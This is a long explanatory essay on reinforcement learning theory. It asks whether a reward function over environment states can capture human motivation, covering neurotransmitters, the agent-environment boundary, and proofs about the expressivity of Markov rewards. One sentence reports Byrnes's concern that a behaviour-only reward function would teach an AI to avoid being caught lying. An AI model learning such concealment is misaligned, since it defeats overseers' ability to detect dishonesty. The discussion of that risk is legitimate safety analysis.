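# Can a reward function over environment states represent human motivation? Neurotransmitters and the boundary of the agent

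## The question and the reinforcement learning terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It grew out of experiments on animal learning in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and since the 1990s psychologists and neuroscientists have used its models to describe how people and animals choose. In the standard model, an agent receives reward from its environment. This is easier to picture for a chess program than for a person, because what makes food, water or company rewarding depends on chemistry inside the body. Anyone who models a person this way has to decide whether that chemistry belongs to the agent or the environment, and then whether a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the environment, can represent human motivation.

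### The loop between agent and environment

The model runs in time steps. At step t, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, S_t, and selects an action, A_t. The environment then moves to a new state, S_{t+1}, and the agent receives a numerical reward, R_{t+1}. The cycle then repeats. A transition function, p(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The steps need not last a fixed amount of time, and an action can be as small as a muscle twitch or as large as a change of career.

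As for where the number comes from, Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, places a component called the critic inside the environment. The critic looks up what has just happened and issues a score, and the rule it follows is the reward function. This rule comes in three forms, which differ in how much of the step they take into account:

- r(s) depends on the state alone;
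- r(s, a) depends on the state and the action;
- r(s, a, s') depends on the state, the action and the state that follows.

For a person at a table with a glass of water, r(s) assigns reward to a state, such as having water in the mouth. r(s, a) assigns it to an action in a state, such as drinking while the glass is full. r(s, a, s') also depends on the next state, so a swallow and a spill can earn different rewards. If a swallow earns 1, a spill earns 0 and an unsteady hand spills one glass in five, the average reward for drinking, r(s, a), is 0.8. All three forms are restricted by the Markov property, which means that the reward depends on the present step and not on anything earlier, unless the state records it.

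The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, which can mean giving up some now for more later. Usually later rewards also count for less. The discounted return from time t is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the person has to stand up, then fill the glass, then drink, and only the drinking earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 the return at the outset is 0.9², or 0.81. With γ = 0 it is nothing, and the agent has no reason to get up.

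A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The value function of a policy, v_π(s), gives the average return from state s onward when the agent follows the policy. Agents seldom know these averages and have to estimate them from experience, and "value function" commonly refers to the estimate as well.

Reward and value often come apart. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses the example of coffee: grinding the beans is not worthwhile in itself, but it has a high value because it leads to the cup. The agent learns this by correcting its predictions as it goes. After each step it works out a reward prediction error,

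δ = R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t),

which is the reward it received plus the (discounted) value it now expects, minus the value it expected before. If the error is positive, the agent raises its estimate for the earlier state. Haas borrows an illustration from weather forecasting. A forecaster who on Monday gives Saturday a 90% chance of rain, and on Tuesday only 60%, can correct Monday's estimate straight away and need not wait for Saturday. In the same way, value spreads backwards from the coffee to the grinding.

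Psychologists who study animals have observed a similar effect, and they distinguish primary from secondary reward. Primary reward is innate. Barto says it generally encourages behaviour that directly affects survival and reproduction, such as eating, drinking or escaping. He also counts the rewards of curiosity as primary, because animals explore without first learning that exploring leads to food. A secondary reward is a stimulus that has become rewarding because it has repeatedly come before a primary one, as the sound of a running tap might for someone who is often thirsty. It stops being rewarding if the pairing stops for long enough.

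In Barto's scheme, the critic that issues primary reward signals belongs to the environment, while the learned predictor that makes the sound of the tap rewarding belongs to the agent. Both are in the animal's head, so under this scheme we can't tell whether a process is part of the agent just from knowing that it takes place in the brain.

### Rewards and reward signals

In ordinary speech and much of neuroscience, a reward is a thing, while in reinforcement learning it is a number. Barto thinks "reward signal" would be a better name for the number. He takes the distinction from Wolfram Schultz, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, who describes rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more" and reward signals as what certain neurons in the brain produce. For example, a glass of water is a reward in Schultz's sense, and the reward signal is the nervous activity that drinking it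 sets off, or the number that represents this activity in a model.

Defining a reward as something that an individual comes back for is broader than the everyday definition. Schultz (2015), in *Reward*, contrasts it with the common idea of a bonus for exceptional performance, like chocolate for good marks at school. The broader definition also deliberately leaves out what the object is made of. Schultz (2006), in *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward*, points out that the functions of rewards depend mainly on their effects on behaviour, and depend less directly on the physics and chemistry of the stimulus than sensory functions do. No analysis of the water in the glass would reveal whether it is a reward for the person in front of it. Scholarpedia's entry *Reward* similarly traces the motivating properties of objects to "internal brain processes".

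Researchers can record the neuronal signals, unlike the concept of reward. Schultz (2015), in a review, regards reward as a theoretical construct and the signals as its measurable physical form. That is reasonable, but it depends on matching the right signal to the right term in the theory. A burst of activity after a sip of water might represent the reward, the value or the prediction error, and these tend to rise and fall together.

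Distinguishing the object from the signal also shows that a modeller who writes "water = +1" leaves out the process that turns water outside the skin into a signal inside it.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose "can be well thought of as" trying to maximize the expected sum of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives at each step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) credit the hypothesis to both Sutton and Michael Littman.

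Each part of the sentence commits its defender to something. A single number means that thirst, ambition and concern for a child all trade off on one scale. A sum means that, discounting aside, only the total matters, however it is spread over a life. Because the agent maximises an expected value, a certain reward of 1 is as good as an even chance of 2 or 0. Because the agent receives the number, it must come from outside whatever does the choosing.

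On the other hand, "can be well thought of as" makes the hypothesis only a claim about how goals can be described, so it could still be true if nobody wants the number as such and no single signal in the brain corresponds to it. The hypothesis also doesn't equate reward with pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a public discussion in 2023 in which Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how the two relate. Taha illustrates the difference with an athlete who endures pain in training for a later goal. This is not a very good example, since an agent whose only punishment was pain and whose only reward was pleasure could also endure the training if it expected enough pleasure from winning.

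Lecturers still teach the hypothesis in its original wording, as Abel and Herrmann did at Edinburgh in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but researchers disagree about whether it is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues look for the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold. Skalse and Abate reject it outright in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*.

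The theory does not specify where the number comes from. It requires only some bounded function from states (or from states and actions) to numbers. Barto considers this a strength, because it allowed the theory to advance without assumptions about how reward signals arise. The gap is harmless for a machine, because a researcher writes the reward function to convey what the machine should achieve. Haas finds matters "thornier" for organisms and cites what the researchers Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. Nobody outside an animal assigns it a reward for an embrace, and it is not obvious that animals have a channel for reward separate from their ordinary senses. An animal senses the taste of an apple and has to assign a value to that taste itself. Haas assumes that minds do this unconsciously and leaves open how.

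If that is right, the model, in which reward comes from the environment, can fit a person only if some of the person counts as part of the environment.

### Why neurotransmitters seem to sit on a boundary

Most nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with chemicals called neurotransmitters. A neuron sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre, and when the pulse reaches the end, the neuron releases transmitter molecules into a narrow gap before the next cell. The molecules drift across and bind to receptors on that cell, which makes it more or less likely to fire a pulse, or changes how it responds to other inputs. The same transmitter can affect two cells differently because their receptors differ. Some transmitters, including dopamine, come from small clusters of cells whose fibres branch widely enough to reach large parts of the brain at once, much as a learning program might send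 one number to all its components.

A neurotransmitter can be said to sit on a boundary, because one cell releases it and another receives it. The signal comes from outside the receiving cell, though it stays inside the skull. The same is true at every synapse where neurotransmitters act, including those in circuits for memory and planning, which most people would want to keep inside the agent. Anatomy therefore does not show which, if any, of these many boundaries separates the agent from its environment.

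### The glass of water

A person comes in from a long walk in the heat, finds a glass of water on the table and drinks it. An hour and several glasses later, the same person sits at the same table in front of an identical glass and does not drink it.

Suppose first that the environment is everything outside the skin. Its state is then the same on both occasions, at least in the respects that seem to matter, because a full glass is within reach each time. A function returns one output for each input, so r(full glass, drink) must be the same number both times. If the number is 1, the agent has as much reason to drink the tenth glass as the first, and will keep drinking as long as there are full glasses and nothing better is available. If it is 0, the agent had no reason to drink the first glass. So if thirst belongs to the agent, the reward is not a function of the environment's state.

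If the reward stays at 1 and thirst acts on the policy instead, the agent can still drink when thirsty and stop when sated, but the reward function no longer explains why it behaves differently on the two occasions. Leaving the last glass is also a mistake under this model, because the agent passes up a reward.

Now move thirst into the environment. The state has two parts, the condition of the body and the glass, and the reward function can treat them jointly:

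r(thirsty, full glass, drink) = 1

r(sated, full glass, drink) = 0

This is formally ordinary. The transition function now includes some physiology, so that walking in the heat makes the person thirstier and drinking makes them less thirsty. When engineers add variables until the reward depends on the state alone, they usually call it state augmentation. Barto calls the part of the environment inside the organism its internal environment. He gives almost this case, "drinking water in a state of thirst", as one where inner and outer conditions together trigger the reward signal.

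The drawback is that the agent is no longer the whole person once thirst counts as part of the environment. Other things would probably have to move there too, since hormones, tiredness and the neurons that turn a swallow into a signal also change what a person finds rewarding. Barto accepts this and treats the agent as the component of an animal that handles reward-based learning. It is less clear whether someone interested in human motivation should accept it, since being thirsty seems to be part of wanting the water.

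Where to draw the line between agent and environment is a separate question from how much a reward function can express once the line is drawn, though the two are easy to confuse. Counting thirst as part of the environment accounts for the two glasses, but not for a person keeping a religious fast who sits thirsty in front of a full glass without touching it. The modeller can add the fast, or the hour of sunset, to the state. Whether such additions always suffice, or whether some motives cannot be represented by any single number however detailed the state, is a mathematical question that moving the line does not by itself answer. Conversely, a reward function that fitted everything a person ever did would show only that the description works with the line in that place, not that thirst is really outside the agent.

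## Conceptual analysis: where the line between agent and environment can be drawn

In the standard model, reward must come from outside the agent, and researchers who apply the model to animals have defined "outside" in several ways. The most obvious boundary is the skin. Most of the others are inside the body, and they differ in how much of the person they count as part of the agent.

### The skin and the limit of control

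Drawing the line at the skin makes thirst hard to represent, because a reward function that depends only on the glass of water cannot distinguish the first drink from the tenth. The skin is also an imprecise boundary. Barto relies on a common-sense idea of where an organism ends and concedes in a footnote that the edge may be hard to define. Water in the mouth can still go back into the glass, and water in the stomach has yet to enter the blood, so a modeller would have to decide at which point the person has received it. The boundary can also extend beyond the skin. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may count as part of the person, who uses it to feel the way, or as one of the surrounding objects.

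Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* uses a different rule, which places whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside it. This rule moves thirst outside the agent, because a person cannot stop being thirsty just by deciding to, any more than they can fill an empty glass that way. Drinking can relieve the thirst and turning on a tap can fill the glass, but an agent affects its environment through actions like these. Muscles are also outside, because a tired or numb arm may not do what the person intends. The reward signal is outside too, since an agent that could set its own reward to any number would have no reason to drink.

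Taken literally, the rule puts too much outside the agent. People can't choose to forget where the tap is, or to expect nothing from a glass of water on a hot day. Likewise, a learner's value estimates in the model change only in response to prediction errors. If the agent includes only what it controls at will, the value function is part of the environment, and the agent is little more than the selection of actions. The rule gives good grounds for putting thirst and the reward signal outside, but we can't use it to decide what belongs inside. The rule also has to allow for degrees of control, since people can hold their breath for a minute or so, and they control their attention less reliably than that.

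### Barto's learner inside the animal

Barto starts from the learning component instead and counts everything else as environment. His simpler diagram shows the usual loop between agent and environment, with the critic inside the environment. His more detailed diagram places the agent inside the organism. The rest of the organism is the internal environment, which includes the critic as part of the nervous system. The internal environment turns sensations from the external environment into states and reward signals for the agent, which outputs decisions.

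*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues, explains why it replaces the word "actions" with "decisions". The agent decides to move in a certain way, but the muscles, which belong to the internal environment, act on the world. The paper calls the simpler diagram "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the model to reward in animals.

Barto writes the two-part state as a vector, s_t = (sⁱ_t, sᵉ_t). Here, the internal component includes dehydration and the external component includes the full glass. The agent receives both and decides to drink, and the muscles of the arm and throat carry out the decision. The critic then detects water entering the dehydrated body and issues a reward signal.

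Barto takes the division into two components from an older psychological account of motivation by Dalbir Bindra, in which

central motive state = (internal state) × (incentive factor).

If thirst is 0.8 and the appeal of the water is 1, the motive has strength 0.8. If either is zero, there is no motive. The zero rule is right for a sated person with a full glass, but doubtful for a thirsty person in an empty room, who will usually go and look for water. To cover the thirsty person, the formula would have to count remembered or expected water as an incentive. Barto follows the formula only roughly, and his framework lets the reward depend on the two components in any way the modeller chooses.

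With the boundary redrawn, every reward signal comes from inside the organism. Praise or a pat on the head may trigger one, but so may a thought or a memory, without any outside event. Singh and colleagues say that this doesn't materially change the reinforcement learning framework, and formally they are right, since the agent still receives a state and a numerical reward.

Later writers have sometimes divided the components between agent and environment differently. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, reproduce the detailed diagram and treat hunger, much as Barto does, as a stimulus that reaches the cognitive system from the body. But they have the internal environment compute secondary reward, which Barto assigns to the agent. The learned appeal of the sound of a running tap is therefore inside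 the agent in Barto's version and outside it in theirs. It is hard to think of any behaviour by a thirsty person that would show which version is correct.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, uses a more anatomical division. One part of the brain, which includes the cortex and basal ganglia, learns from experience. Another part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, steers that learning and contains an inborn reward function with rules such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". Thirst and the reward for relieving it would belong to the steering part, and knowing where to find a glass would belong to the learning part. This division is close to Barto's but easier to test, because anatomists could find that the functions are not where Byrnes puts them.

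In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of reward function. A "behaviorist" reward function depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world. The rule that rewards drinking when thirsty qualifies if the body counts as part of the world, because the reward doesn't depend on what the person is thinking. The other kind also takes the agent's thoughts as an input. If someone realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment, Byrnes holds that the realisation itself brings a reward. He thinks that many human social and moral drives work like this, including the small pleasure of imagining a friend's approval. His interest in the distinction comes from AI safety. A reward function that has access only to outward behaviour penalises only the lies it detects, so he expects it to teach an AI to avoid being caught.

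If rewards can depend on thoughts, Barto's diagram needs some adjustment, because the agent in it sends only decisions to the internal environment. A modeller could count thinking as an action, which Barto's scheme allows because an agent's actions can be entirely internal. Alternatively, the modeller could write the reward as r(s, a, z), where z is the state of the learner, and accept that it no longer depends only on the environment and the action.

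It isn't obvious that either change is necessary. Suppose that a thirsty walker remembers a bottle at the bottom of the rucksack, and the expected return jumps from 0.2 to 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the prediction error is

δ = 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7,

although no reward has arrived. Good news that comes from thinking can therefore drive learning in the ordinary model, and the delayed compliment might be a case of this.

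Byrnes's spider example is a better argument. Evolution could build a reward function that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but not one that directly detects an unseen spider nearby. If the only punishment came from seeing the spider, a person could close their eyes and feel better. The thought of an unseen spider might still be unpleasant at first, because it resembles the sight of one, but without any punishment the person would learn that the thought was harmless and the fear would fade. Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this by generalising before it issues the reward signal, so that the thought of a nearby spider produces real punishment each time and the fear lasts.

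Researchers could in principle tell the two apart, because a learned expectation should extinguish without further punishment, while a reward that depends on thoughts should not. This assumes that nothing else keeps the fear going, such as being bitten after looking away, which would teach someone to fear unseen spiders in the usual way. If Byrnes is right, his own division also becomes less clean, because something learned helps determine the reward.

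He also describes people who in effect edit their own reward functions, for example by taking naltrexone for an opioid addiction. The reward function still favours the drug, but the person has learned to expect harm from it and acts on that expectation. If the line is where Barto draws it, taking the tablet is an ordinary action on the internal environment, like drinking when thirsty, whereas if the line is at the skin, the agent has altered itself.

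Some neuroscientists dislike the vocabulary itself. Byrnes describes a disagreement with his friend Eli Sennesh, though he says Sennesh doesn't necessarily endorse his account. Sennesh objects to calling the brain a reinforcement learner partly because "reward" suggests something out in the environment, whereas the brain has an internal function built from its own signals. He also objects to the implication that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum, but that is unrelated to the boundary. Byrnes keeps the term because AI researchers would recognise the brain's algorithms as reinforcement learning, and because psychologists used "reinforcement" first. Most of this disagreement goes away if the environment has an internal part. Still, Sennesh has a point that the word "reward" makes it easy to confuse the signal in the brain with an external object, such as a glass of water.

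### Three roles for a neurochemical

A neurochemical could enter the equations in at least three ways, and they put it in different places.

The chemical could be a state variable that carries information about what the body needs. Barto's examples from Bindra include blood sugar, dehydration and hormone levels. Vasopressin, a hormone that the brain releases when the blood becomes too concentrated, might be such a variable for thirst. The chemical's level is then part of the internal environment and an input to the reward function. The agent will normally need access to it too, because a learner that could not detect dehydration could not determine when drinking was worthwhile.

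A neurochemical could also be the reward signal itself, the number that the critic issues after a swallow. In that case it is the output of the reward function. It passes from the environment's side to the agent, so it is more a signal between the two than a part of either.

The remaining possibility is that the chemical carries a quantity that the learner computes or sets for itself. The obvious candidate is the prediction error, since computing it requires the agent's own value estimates. A chemical might instead set the learning rate (how far each error moves an estimate) or the discount factor. All of these are inside the agent. However, Barto allows an agent's actions to include secreting a hormone or adjusting a processing parameter. A hormone released this way would result from a decision, and once released it would be part of the internal environment.

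A chemical's activity would depend on which of these roles it played. Suppose drinking when thirsty earns a reward of 1, and no further reward is expected afterwards. If the person had expected 0.7, the prediction error is 0.3. After enough repetitions, the person expects the full 1 and the error falls to zero. A chemical that carried the reward signal would respond as strongly to the familiar drink as to the surprising one, whereas one that carried the prediction error would stop responding once the drink was familiar. One that tracked the state of the body would change gradually as the water reached the blood, whatever the person had expected. Researchers have disagreed about which description fits dopamine.

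So there is no general answer to whether neurochemicals are part of the environment. One substance might even have several of these roles, if its slow background level affected some cells and its short bursts affected others.

### Boundaries from statistics and causes

A modeller might hope to let mathematics find the line. One candidate is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside in the sense that

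p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

Abel and colleagues mention Markov blankets in passing as one way to formalise an agent's boundary. Given the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside gives no further information about the inside.

However, a person has many Markov blankets. For example, some nerve cells respond to the concentration of the fluid around them. Given that concentration and the other signals reaching such a cell, whether the glass on the table is full has no further effect on it. The cell's surface is therefore a blanket, at least approximately. So is the collection of nerves and blood vessels through which the rest of the body affects the brain, and so is the surface of the body together with its sense organs. The equation can be used to test a proposed boundary, but all of these would pass, so it can't settle whether to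 draw the boundary at the skin or around Barto's learner.

Causal methods are meant to identify which part of a system is the source of its own actions. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The ball and its operator cause the wall's movement, so the wall is a poor candidate for an agent. They cite a method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in a causal model, and Kenton's group states that the result depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If the model contains only "glass" and "drinking", the whole person appears to be what turns one into the other. If the modeller adds the concentration of the blood, the activity of the critic and the decision to drink, there are several smaller candidates for the agent.

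### The little person in the head

One objection to Barto's scheme is that its agent is a homunculus, a little person inside the head, rather than the whole person. The agent has no thirst or muscles. It even lacks some of its memories, because Barto counts memories, beliefs and knowledge among the "informational" aspects of the internal environment, which determine whether something is novel or surprising. When a person keeping a religious fast doesn't drink, the thirst and possibly the belief in the fast are outside the agent, which contains a policy and some learned values. It seems strange to attribute the person's motive to that policy and those values alone.

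Part of the objection concerns an infinite regress. If a person drinks because an agent inside them wants reward signals, we would have to explain why that agent wants them, and so on. This is not a serious problem, because the learner does not have to want anything. It subtracts one number from another, corrects an estimate and selects the action with the highest estimate. A short computer program can do all of this. Barto also points out that an organism may contain many learners, each possibly with its own reward signal, and nobody would regard them all as people.

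The complaint that the person has gone missing is harder to answer. The usual reply is that where to draw the line is a modelling choice, and that putting thirst in the environment does not deny that it is the person's own. Abel and colleagues give the most general argument for this reply. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in light of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior commitment by the observer, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

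Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. An observer could say that its goal is 20 degrees, just as they could say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill, so separating meaningful goals from trivial ones requires a further principle. Observed behaviour can't provide that principle, because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all actions equally good and is therefore consistent with anything a system does.

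The condition on adapting is the most useful one for the glass of water, because whether the person has adapted depends on whether the observer places thirst inside or outside the agent. If the boundary is at the skin, the person drinks from the first full glass but leaves the last one, so the same input has led to different behaviour and the agent appears to have changed. If the boundary is around the learner, thirst is part of the input, so the two inputs differ and the agent may be following one fixed policy.

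Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but their argument shows only that the choice depends on commitments that the system itself does not determine. Some commitments may still be much better than others for predicting or explaining what the system does. The paper leaves open how to choose a frame, and its argument is philosophical, without a formal definition or proof.

Treating the boundary as a choice adequately answers the homunculus objection, because we then don't have to identify the person with the learner. But if a modeller moves thirst into the environment, part of the person's motivation moves with it, so explaining why the person drinks requires looking at both the environment and the learner.

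### What changes when the line moves

The choice of where to draw the line affects the value function, as Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. His main example is a program that learns to play a video game from the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the image before the learning algorithm receives it, and they can treat the shrinking as the last step of the environment or the first step of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the correct value function is generally different, because it is defined over coarse screens in the first case and detailed ones in the second.

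He makes the point precise with an example that has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one available action. The action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell A from B and predicts 0.5 in both. This prediction is always wrong if the boundary is drawn so that A and B are separate states, but exactly right if they count as a single state with a random reward. A standard theorem about how well such a learner must perform guarantees an average reward of only −0.5 under the first description and 0.5 under the second. The learner is the same in both cases and actually earns 0.5.

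In the case of the glass, A could be thirst and B satiety, and the learner cannot tell which holds. One researcher could say that a drink is worth 1 or 0 depending on the state and that the learner has misjudged it, while another could say that it is worth 0.5 and the learner is correct. A neuroscientist looking for "the value of water" in the brain has to choose between these descriptions before judging whether a recording is accurate.

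Jiang finds that many algorithms are unaffected by the choice of boundary, as long as the learner's representation of its inputs stays fixed. This condition also matters for people. Relabelling thirst as part of the environment doesn't change how a person behaves, but they would behave very differently if their brain stopped receiving information about thirst.

### Boundaries that leak

All the lines so far assume that the agent and the environment affect each other only through the channels in the diagram. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, questions this assumption with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and he can treat himself as a fixed point outside it. The standard reinforcement learning model treats every agent this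 way. Emmy acts in the real world. She is made of the same material as her environment, parts of it can change her, and she has no clearly defined inputs and outputs.

*Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* extends the argument to people. It imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants from what they type. When a cat walks across the keyboard, the AI receives input that didn't come from the person. The essay argues that using speech or gesture instead would only postpone the problem, because no physical channel carries all of a person's output and nothing else. It also mentions people who drink alcohol to lower their inhibitions. Drinking wine may produce a reward signal, but the alcohol also enters the brain and changes how the person decides and learns. This effect on the agent doesn't pass through either the state or the reward.

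Water has a milder version of the same effect. Severe dehydration causes confusion, so a lack of water acts on the learner directly as well as signalling that the body needs a drink. A commenter on the essay suggested a narrower conclusion, that one can always designate a channel but can never be sure that only the intended source will use it. This fits neurotransmitters well. If a modeller decides that a certain chemical carries the reward signal, a drug that binds to the same receptors can deliver that signal when there is no reward.

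These arguments show that no boundary around a person is exact, but an approximate one may still be useful. Some of the problems in *Embedded Agency* also don't arise for a psychologist. Emmy has to fit a model of the world, including herself, into her own head, but a researcher describing someone else drinking water does not. The researcher does have to check whether the errors from using an approximate boundary are small enough to ignore, which is more likely for a glass of water than for a bottle of wine.

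Memory can also be located in the environment. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a particular other observation came earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be dropped from the history and the next observation can still be predicted equally well. The agent therefore has less to remember, because the environment stores some of the information.

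They also ran simulations in which agents had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. The agents could see only the area around them and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. For some agents, a visible path marked the shortest route. A simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path earned more total reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, learners of this type needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. In some comparisons, a random path or a few landmarks also allowed a smaller learner to match a larger one, so the agents were not just following a trail to the goal.

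But most of these markings were there before the agent arrived, so they are more like signposts than a memory of its own past. In a closer test, the agent left a fading trail as it moved. The trail seemed to help learners of nearly every size, but the evidence that it replaced memory was statistically significant at only one size. For a talk at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, Martin described the boundary as "more porous than typically assumed", at least with respect to memory. The experiments concern only memory, and their reward function stays in the environment.

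Suppose that the person drinking water leaves each empty glass on the table. The scene outside the skin then differs between the two occasions, so a reward function could assign 1 to drinking with no empty glasses in view and 0 to drinking with several. This would work as long as the empty glasses stayed there. If someone cleared the table, the person would still not be thirsty, but the reward function would wrongly assign 1 to drinking the next glass.

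## Mathematical proofs: which motives a reward function can and cannot express

Mathematically, whether a reward function can fit a person depends heavily on what counts as fitting, wherever the modeller draws the line between agent and environment. A reward function that makes the person's actual behaviour optimal nearly always exists, but there is often none that also ranks everything the person might have done instead.

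### A reward function that fits any behaviour

Let π(s) be what the person does in state s, and set

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises this reward does exactly what the person does, because any other action loses a point that later steps cannot make up. For the person keeping a religious fast, leaving the glass alone earns 1 before sunset and drinking earns 1 after it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the same construction with −1 in place of 0. It concludes that the reward hypothesis is true if a goal is defined as a desired policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) likewise calls the problem "rather trivial" under this definition.

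The construction explains nothing, because the modeller has to know the behaviour before writing the function. It would work just as well for someone who poured the water over their head every afternoon, and it can't predict what the person will do in a state where nobody has observed them. A useful reward function is much shorter than a full description of the behaviour it accounts for. If drinking when thirsty earns 1, then getting up, finding a glass and turning on the tap all follow without separate entries.

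The construction also assumes that the person always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose someone has tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the rest, and nothing in the state predicts which. An ordinary reward function can make the two drinks equally good, but then having tea every day is just as good as the 70:30 mixture. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids this by applying the usual axioms of rational choice only to chance events in the environment and not to the agent's own randomness. The agent can then earn a bonus for varying its choices. In the standard version, with a bonus of weight 1, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so tea must be worth ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than coffee to produce the 70:30 mixture.

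Rewarding states alone is more restrictive. A woman asks a colleague whether he has read her report, and he hasn't. He can admit it or lie, and either way she nods and goes back to work. If the state records only where people are and what they are doing, both answers lead to the same next state, s', and each has the value

r(s) + γV(s').

The agent must therefore be indifferent between them, so r(s) cannot express a preference for honesty. With r(s, a), the modeller can deduct a point for lying. The modeller could also keep r(s) and add the man's memory of the lie to the state, but this changes the motive slightly, because an agent that loses reward only while it remembers lying would lie more readily if it expected to forget.

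### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

People's motives also affect what they settle for when they can't have their first choice. The trivial reward function leaves this out, because it gives every departure from the actual behaviour the same reward, 0.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues consider more demanding goals. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can define her task in three ways:

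- as a set of acceptable policies, each of which must be better than every policy outside the set;
- as a partial ordering of policies, in which she might call some great, some good and some terrible, and leave others unranked;
- as a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty".

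A reward function expresses the task if the returns it produces from the starting state match Alice's ranking. For each kind of task, the paper proves that at least one combination of task and environment has no Markov reward function that does this. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the result for acceptable policies as if such a task existed in every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a reward function can pick out either action or both.

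Some of these failures involve situations that never arise. For example, a person might want to be someone who would not betray a friend under threat, although nobody ever threatens them. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches have the same expected return, whatever the reward in that state, so no reward function favours the loyal policy. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a preference between policies comes from a preference between the outcomes they produce. This assumption is reasonable for an engineer, but it leaves out people who care about their character as well as what happens.

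Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. It calculates how often the agent would visit each state, counting later visits for less, under each acceptable policy and under each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding the results gives a policy's expected return. Each of Alice's requirements therefore becomes a linear equation or inequality, and linear programming can solve them together. If rewards can be any real number, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If they must come from a finite list, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

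The researchers tried the algorithm on small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting. At nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. These failures are not confined to a few contrived examples. But random sets of policies are not a sample of human motives, so we can't infer how often a reward function would fail to express a real person's goals.

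### Two presents that have to match

A parent wants to treat two children alike. On each child's birthday the parent gives either a bicycle (A) or books (B), and doesn't mind which as long as both children get the same gift. The state records whose birthday it is, but not what the other child received.

There are four policies: AA, BB, AB and BA. Write r₁(A) for the reward for giving the first child a bicycle, and so on. Ignoring discounting,

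V(AA) + V(BB) = r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(B) = V(AB) + V(BA).

The values of AA and BB add up to the same total as the values of AB and BA, so AA and BB can't both be better than both mixed policies. If AA and BB are both optimal, then either present is optimal on either birthday, so AB and BA are optimal too. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies all the second child's terms by the same factor.

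Adjusting the rewards doesn't remove the problem. If a bicycle earns 2 for the first child and 0 for the second, and books earn 1 for either child, then giving both children bicycles (AA) or both children books (BB) totals 2, but giving the first a bicycle and the second books (AB) totals 3.

A modeller could ignore the parent's indifference and reward only bicycles. The children would then get matching presents, but only because the agent is rewarded for bicycles, not for fairness. If the shop had one bicycle left, this agent would give it to one child and books to the other, whereas the fair parent would buy books for both.

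The problem disappears once the state on the second birthday includes the first present:

r(first child got A, give A) = 1

r(first child got B, give B) = 1

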